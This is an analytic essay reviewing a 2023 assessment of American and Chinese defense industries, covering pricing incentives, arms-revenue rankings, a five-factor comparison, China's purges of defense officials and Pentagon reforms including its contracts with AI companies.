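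China's system could still be highly centralized, as they describe it, if top leaders can force cooperation on a few favored projects while the rest depend on bargaining within the bureaucracy.

Their example of fragmentation is less convincing. In January 2011, during a visit by the American defense secretary, the first publicized test flight of the J-20 fighter apparently surprised Hu Jintao, then China's president. His surprise suggests poor communication between military and civilian leaders, but it is weak evidence about how the aircraft's designers and builders worked together.

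Contracts are another problem. PLA analysts told Cheung that a contract for a complex weapon could be as short as one or two pages. Many contracts did not define quality, price or schedule, which left the PLA with little to enforce if a weapon arrived late or worked badly.

Corruption also raises costs. A court sentenced CSIC's former general manager, Sun Bo, to 12 years in prison in 2019, and its former chairman later came under investigation. Cheung and Mahnken knew of no public evidence of corruption on the same scale at other arms firms. The heads of several of those firms were later purged, so CSIC no longer looks like an exception.

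### How a 5 percent margin rewards higher costs

The pricing system gave companies a reason to be wasteful. Under the "cost-plus" model Cheung and Mahnken describe, the PLA pays a contractor's actual costs plus a 5 percent profit.

Suppose a radar costs RMB 100 million to build. The PLA pays RMB 105 million, and the company earns RMB 5 million. If the company cuts the cost to RMB 80 million, the price falls to RMB 84 million and the profit to RMB 4 million. The PLA saves RMB 21 million, but the company earns RMB 1 million less. If the cost instead rises to RMB 120 million, the profit rises to RMB 6 million.

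A fixed price would reverse this incentive. At RMB 105 million per radar, the same cut in costs would raise the company's profit from RMB 5 million to RMB 25 million. But a company paid a fixed price may save money by lowering quality, or may refuse work whose cost it cannot predict. Fixed prices also require contracts that specify what the company must deliver, and China's short contracts often did not.

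### Old evidence and newer reforms

Much of this evidence was about a decade old when Cheung and Mahnken published their report. They drew the discussion of weaknesses from a chapter in a 2014 study by the research organization RAND. The point about short contracts comes from a 2011 interview, and the description of cost-plus pricing comes from a 2012 Chinese book. They mention a 2009 reform meeting and pilot projects announced in 2014, which they call modest steps, and they predict fierce opposition from the industry.

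In 2019, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, China's top government and military bodies, went further and introduced new rules for setting and negotiating the prices of military products. Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, describe this change in an analysis that the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita summarized in *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026). The PLA still buys some weapons from a single supplier without competition, but it increasingly uses tenders, competitive negotiations and requests for quotations.

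The new rules seem to be lowering prices. Several subsidiaries of the big state firms have reported price cuts, and one, owned by the ground-weapons maker NORINCO, blamed the rules for a fall in its revenue. The 2023 report therefore understates how much pricing had already changed. These company reports do not show that cost-plus pricing has disappeared, or that contracts and coordination have improved as much as pricing.

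### The newest revenue figures

Cheung and Mahnken compared the two arms industries using a *Defense News* ranking based on 2021 revenue. The world's top 20 firms included eight American and seven Chinese ones. The American firms earned $236 billion from defense and the Chinese firms $117 billion. With civilian sales included, the Chinese firms had more revenue, $441 billion to $309 billion.

SIPRI's newest list of the world's 100 largest arms producers shows a wider American lead. The 38 American companies on the list earned $352 billion from arms in 2025 (Lopes da Silva, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*, 2026), while the eight Chinese companies earned $98 billion (VnExpress, *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch*, 2026).

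| Year | Companies counted | US arms revenue | Chinese arms revenue | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Top 20 | $236 billion | $117 billion | 2.0 to 1 | Cheung and Mahnken |
| 2024 | Top 20 | $254 billion | $76 billion | 3.4 to 1 | Scarazzato and colleagues |
| 2024 | Top 100 | $334 billion | $88 billion | 3.8 to 1 | Scarazzato and colleagues |
| 2025 | Top 100 | $352 billion | $98 billion | 3.6 to 1 | Lopes da Silva; VnExpress |

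The American lead has probably grown less than the table suggests, because the two rankings estimate Chinese arms sales differently. *Defense News* treated 37 percent of AVIC's 2021 revenue as military, or $30 billion. Scarazzato and colleagues put the military share at 25 percent in 2024, or $20 billion, although AVIC's total revenue was almost the same. They warn that their figure for AVIC is highly uncertain. Their list also omits CASIC, which earned $13 billion from defense in 2021, according to *Defense News*. Using the higher AVIC figure and including CASIC would reduce the American lead in 2024 from 3.8:1 to about 3:1.

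SIPRI's own growth rates show the trend better because they compare the same companies from one year to the next and adjust for inflation. Chinese arms revenue fell by 10 percent in 2024, when corruption cases delayed or canceled major contracts, and rose by 3.2 percent in 2025. American arms revenue rose by 3.8 percent in 2024 and 3.6 percent in 2025.

Rzeczpospolita reported that China's defense spending grew by 32 percent in real terms over five years, but Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens found that defense revenue fell at four of the seven large state groups they studied. Between 2021 and 2025 it dropped by 10 percent at NORINCO and 14 percent at CASC, which makes ballistic missiles and space rockets, but rose by 18 percent at AVIC. They attribute the declines to lower prices as well as the purges. Delayed contracts and lower prices both reduce a company's revenue, but only delays leave the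 PLA with fewer weapons, since lower prices let it buy the same number for less.

American revenue is just as hard to interpret. Scarazzato and colleagues report that the estimated cost of Sentinel, the new US land-based nuclear missile, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2024. When the Pentagon pays for such an overrun, the contractor's revenue rises even though the military gets no additional missiles.

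## The five-factor verdict and how it has held up

In *The Decisive Decade*, Cheung and Mahnken compared the American and Chinese techno-security systems on five factors. They concluded that the American system is better organized for a long competition, but that it has serious flaws and limited time to fix them.

| Factor | What it covers | Country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | How serious each country thinks the threat to it is | China |
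| Leadership and coordination | Whether direction comes from the top or from many separate agencies | Even |
| Governance | How rules, rewards and penalties shape behavior | United States |
| Public-private ties and civil-military integration | How closely the state works with private firms, and how open military work is to them | United States |
| Self-reliance and global engagement | How a country balances its own production against work with foreign partners | United States |

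### The reasons for the scores

China leads on threat perception because it started earlier. Its leaders began treating the United States as a high-priority threat in the late 1990s and quietly mobilized their research and industry. American officials thought Chinese technology was too far behind to matter much, and by Cheung and Mahnken's account the United States did not mobilize until the late 2010s. They add that it has "finally woken up", so China's lead is more a head start than a lasting advantage. But the United States still has to divide its attention between China, Russia and the Middle East.

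On governance, they consider the American approach far superior. China relies on administrative orders and penalties, and under Xi Jinping this has meant frequent, harsh crackdowns on the military and on technology companies. The United States mostly uses rewards, such as the chance to make a profit. This contrast oversimplifies weapons buying, because according to the same report, American acquisition gives companies few incentives to take risks and discourages them from fixing problems quickly.

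The United States leads on public-private ties because it has decades of experience combining public and private institutions. China has only begun to bring private firms into military work, and Cheung and Mahnken expect it to keep them in a supporting role for a long time.

Finally, the United States leads in global engagement. It can meet its own needs at home and supplies other countries, while China wants self-reliance but still depends on foreign technology. If the two countries cut their technological ties, each would try to build a bloc of partners, and the United States already has a network of them. China's best opportunity is in newer fields such as 5G, quantum technology and biotechnology.

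American habits weaken this lead. The United States was ahead for so long that it had little interest in foreign technology, and its export rules slow joint projects. An initiative to connect its arms industry with those of Australia, Britain and Canada had made little progress by 2023.

### The even score on coordination

The two countries tie on leadership and coordination because their systems suit different kinds of innovation. In China, top leaders choose the priorities and direct resources to them, which Cheung and Mahnken think suits rapid catch-up and risky early work on disruptive technology. In the United States, several agencies with their own missions share the work, which they think suits steady, routine development. The United States would therefore lead on this factor if military technology changes incrementally, and China would lead if it changes radically. Cheung and Mahnken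 call the type of change to come the big unknown.

Their evidence that China would do better under radical change is thin. China's main centrally directed successes, such as nuclear weapons and human spaceflight, repeated what other countries had already done. Catching up with a known technology is easier than discovering a new one. The report itself says China is only now moving from absorbing foreign technology to original innovation.

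The American record also fits the theory badly. Stealth aircraft were a radical change, but they came from the decentralized system, which supposedly suits routine work. DARPA also complicates the contrast between centralized and decentralized systems, because it is a central agency for breakthroughs within a decentralized one.

### How much depends on the weights

Cheung and Mahnken do not weight the five factors or quantify the leads. They say only that the three factors in which the United States leads are "especially critical" to how well a system performs.

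If every factor counts equally, the United States wins three to one, with one tie. Threat perception, where China leads, would have to count three times as much as each of the other factors to offset the three American leads. The verdict is more sensitive to the scores than to the weights. China would win three to two if it took the lead on both coordination and public-private ties.

### Doubts about public-private ties

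The verdict that the United States leads on public-private ties is hard to reconcile with the report's own second chapter. Cheung and Mahnken call those ties strained there and say that officials are often suspicious of the arms industry's views. They describe the acquisition system as so large and complex "as to defy reform", and the Pentagon as increasingly isolated from many of the most innovative commercial companies.

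Their example is Mike Brown, who directed the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings new technology into the military quickly. Complaints that his unit had taken shortcuts in hiring and contracting ended his candidacy to run Pentagon acquisition. They see this as a sign that the government praises innovation without accepting what it requires. The case is weak evidence for that unless the complaints were trivial.

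The score could still be right despite these criticisms, because it only compares the two countries. An aging American partnership may still be better than a Chinese one that has barely begun. But a chapter of the 2018 volume gives reason to doubt even this comparison.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and China-US Strategic Competition*, Daniel Alderman and Jonathan Ray draw each country's research and development as a triangle of commercial companies, universities and defense firms. During the Cold War, export controls and other barriers kept the American and Soviet triangles largely apart. But the American and Chinese triangles were joined at two corners, because companies and universities in the two countries shared researchers, money and laboratories even as their governments guarded military projects. A technology could therefore reach the other country's arms industry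 through a company or university.

The last step depends on whether companies will work with the military. American technology firms complained about the Pentagon's bureaucracy and had large civilian markets to serve instead. The Defense Innovation Unit's first office opened in Silicon Valley in August 2015 and had reportedly offered no contracts by May 2016.

Alderman and Ray saw few barriers to the Chinese government's use of commercial firms. They found it hard to imagine Baidu, a Chinese search company with a large AI program, refusing to share its algorithms with the state. But Google had regularly contested government demands for data. They argued that even if Baidu's technology was worse, China might put it to use more easily and quickly than the United States could use Google's.

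This argument rests more on the nature of authoritarian government than on observed cases. Alderman and Ray present the Baidu comparison as a hypothetical and write that China is "presumably" able to compel cooperation. A government that can demand an algorithm still needs engineers who can build it into a weapon, and divisions within China's arms industry make that integration harder.

Both assessments can be right, because having easy access to companies is different from working productively with them. China's advantage should matter most where a commercial product needs little change for military use. The American lead on this factor is therefore less secure than the score implies, especially in AI.

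### Six routes to new technology

Alderman and Ray identify six ways in which China pursues AI and other emerging technologies:

1. **Domestic research:** state plans choose priority fields and direct money to them. The plan for 2016–2020 was the first national five-year plan to mention AI.
2. **Academic exchange:** Chinese researchers, some with military ties, take part in international science. Li Deyi, a PLA major general, chaired China's national AI association and published a paper on carpool routing with an American researcher in 2014.
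3. **Research investment across borders:** Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley, and the American computer maker Dell set up a joint AI laboratory with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
4. **Mergers and acquisitions:** Chinese firms buy foreign companies for their technology. A state-backed chip fund created in September 2014 had contributed to five offers for foreign companies by the end of that year.
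5. **Recruitment:** government programs bring in experts from abroad. One research institute advertised up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) in funds for recruits.
6. **Espionage:** Chinese hackers steal designs, and smugglers evade export controls. In 2016 a Chinese national, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to hack into Boeing and other American defense contractors.

Most of these routes depended on open ties that have since narrowed. The United States tightened its screening of foreign investment in 2018 and later restricted chip sales. China therefore has to rely more on its own research, which is where Alderman and Ray saw its main test. They doubted that buying or copying technology would create a culture of risk-taking, and thought that without one China would remain dependent on foreign ideas. They thought the United States faced a different test, which was to reform procurement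 and persuade private companies to take part.

### The advice in the 2023 report

Cheung and Mahnken give much of their 2023 advice by criticizing current practice. Their first priority is to repair the government's relationship with industry, which they call critical to long-term competition with China.

They also want more money for young hardware companies, which private investors tend to neglect until the companies' products are more mature. They welcomed the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, created in December 2022 to attract private investment to military priorities, but treated it as only a first step.

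Third, they favor developing weapons with allies. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft, in Australia, and Anduril worked with the Australian navy on an uncrewed submarine, the Ghost Shark. Australian money and interest helped bring the projects there, as did the chance to limit the reach of American export rules.

Finally, they call for a new institution to control dual-use and emerging technologies, because they consider the current process ad hoc and underdeveloped. They do not say how it would work or which powers it would take from existing agencies. Stricter controls could also slow the joint projects with allies that they want to encourage, so the new body would have to restrict China's access while making exchanges with allies easier.

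If the acquisition system really cannot be reformed, the recommended new funds and overseas projects can only work around it. They may produce useful prototypes, but the Pentagon still has to buy weapons in quantity through the old system.

### The purges in China

The strongest new evidence for the governance score comes from China's purges. In 2023, Cheung and Mahnken described the rise of a "defense industry faction" of senior officials with close ties to arms production. After the Party congress of October 2022, four of them held seats on the 24-member Politburo, one of the Party's top decision-making bodies, which was the faction's largest share ever. Cheung and Mahnken thought the faction's continued rise could bring the industry more resources.

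They listed seven members of the faction, and at least three have since fallen:

- **Zhang Youxia** managed the PLA's armaments from 2012 to 2017 and became a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Party leadership expelled him in September 2026. Investigators accused him of forming cliques, disloyalty and taking huge bribes in return for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).
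- **Ma Xingrui** was general manager of the missile and rocket maker CASC from 2007 to 2011 and later Party secretary of Xinjiang. The Party expelled him in July 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026). In November prosecutors charged him with taking bribes, and the accusations cover his work as a general manager as well as his government posts, according to AsiaOne's *China indicts ex-Politburo member Ma Xingrui for bribery* (2026).
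- **Jin Zhuanglong** was the first member of the faction to head the industry ministry, which oversees arms production. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed his expulsion, Xinhua reported.

Two others, the former NORINCO chief Zhang Guoqing and the space engineer Yuan Jiajun, appear to have avoided being purged at least until July 2026. Associated Press' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in Xi’s anti-corruption campaign* (2026) counted three purged members of the current Politburo by then, Ma and two generals. That count does not cover the remaining two officials, Zhang Qingwei and Hao Peng, who belonged only to the larger Central Committee.

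The purges extend well beyond this faction. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the military's chief of joint staff, were removed together, leaving only two active members, including Xi, on a state commission that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In July the Party also expelled Gu Jun, a former general manager of China National Nuclear Corporation, whom investigators suspect of bribery, according to Global Times' *Three former senior officials expelled from CPC for serious violations* (2026).

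Corruption reached the defense industry's regulator. In August a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of the agency, to ten years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan ($8.15 million), according to Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). He had also directed the agency's center for reviewing military projects. The court found that he helped people with administrative approvals and equity investments, so the private money now flowing into the industry may have given officials new opportunities to take bribes.

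The official charges call for some caution because analysts see the campaign as a way to enforce loyalty to Xi as well as to root out corruption, the Associated Press noted. If the charges are true, corruption reached a man who once managed the PLA's weapons. But China's governance looks weak even if they are a pretext, because that would mean officials can lose their posts for reasons unrelated to their work.

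The purges also cast doubt on the even score for coordination, because a system that relies on direction from the top suffers more when its top posts are empty. But the damage to production may be temporary. Chinese arms revenue fell in 2024 and began to recover in 2025 while the investigations continued. The leadership claims, according to Xinhua, that the campaign has made the military more cohesive and effective, but that would be hard to test without a war.

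### American reform and military AI

The American government has since tried to change the system that Cheung and Mahnken thought beyond reform. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced an overhaul of acquisition that puts speed first, favors commercial products and makes senior officials responsible for whole groups of related programs. The plan reflects much of the 2023 diagnosis. Its success will depend on whether weapons reach the military sooner, which will take years to judge for large programs.

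The Pentagon's relations with AI companies have become closer but also more contentious. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

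This dispute supports Alderman and Ray's view that American companies can refuse the state in ways that Chinese companies probably cannot. It also shows that the American government is willing to use penalties as well as rewards. But the Pentagon did not lose access to AI when one company refused, because it had contracts with several of that company's competitors.

Both militaries are adopting AI, but it is hard to tell from public evidence which is using it better. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened an AI platform, GenAI.mil, to its military and civilian staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model available. Such a tool can speed up office work without changing how forces fight. China wants to prepare for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, and in September 2025 it paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles through Beijing. The parade showed that the equipment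 exists, but not how independently it operates or how well troops can use it.

### What the five factors leave out

None of the five factors measures how many weapons a country can build or how long its stocks would last in a war. Cheung and Mahnken thought the war in Ukraine had shown the PLA that it needed adequate stockpiles, but in their verdict they did not consider whether US stockpiles were adequate.

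In January 2023, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision munitions less than a week into a war over Taiwan. Better relations with companies would help refill those stocks, but only if the Pentagon also placed large, steady orders.

Shipbuilding raises a similar problem. American yards build about half as many attack submarines a year as the navy and AUKUS require. According to the ranking Cheung and Mahnken used, the Chinese state shipbuilder CSSC had revenue of $92.6 billion in 2021, almost ten times as much as HII, a major American warship builder. About 80 percent of CSSC's revenue came from non-military work. A commercial shipyard cannot simply switch to building submarines, but it keeps busy the docks, suppliers and skilled workers that a navy could draw on in a long war.

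These comparisons limit what the verdict can predict but do not refute it, because a well-organized system can still have too few missiles and shipyards. Organization mainly affects a country's future weapons, while a war in the next few years would depend on existing stocks and factories. At the 16-year pace that Cheung and Mahnken cite for American programs, an idea from 2023 would become a working weapon in 2039, well after their "decisive decade."
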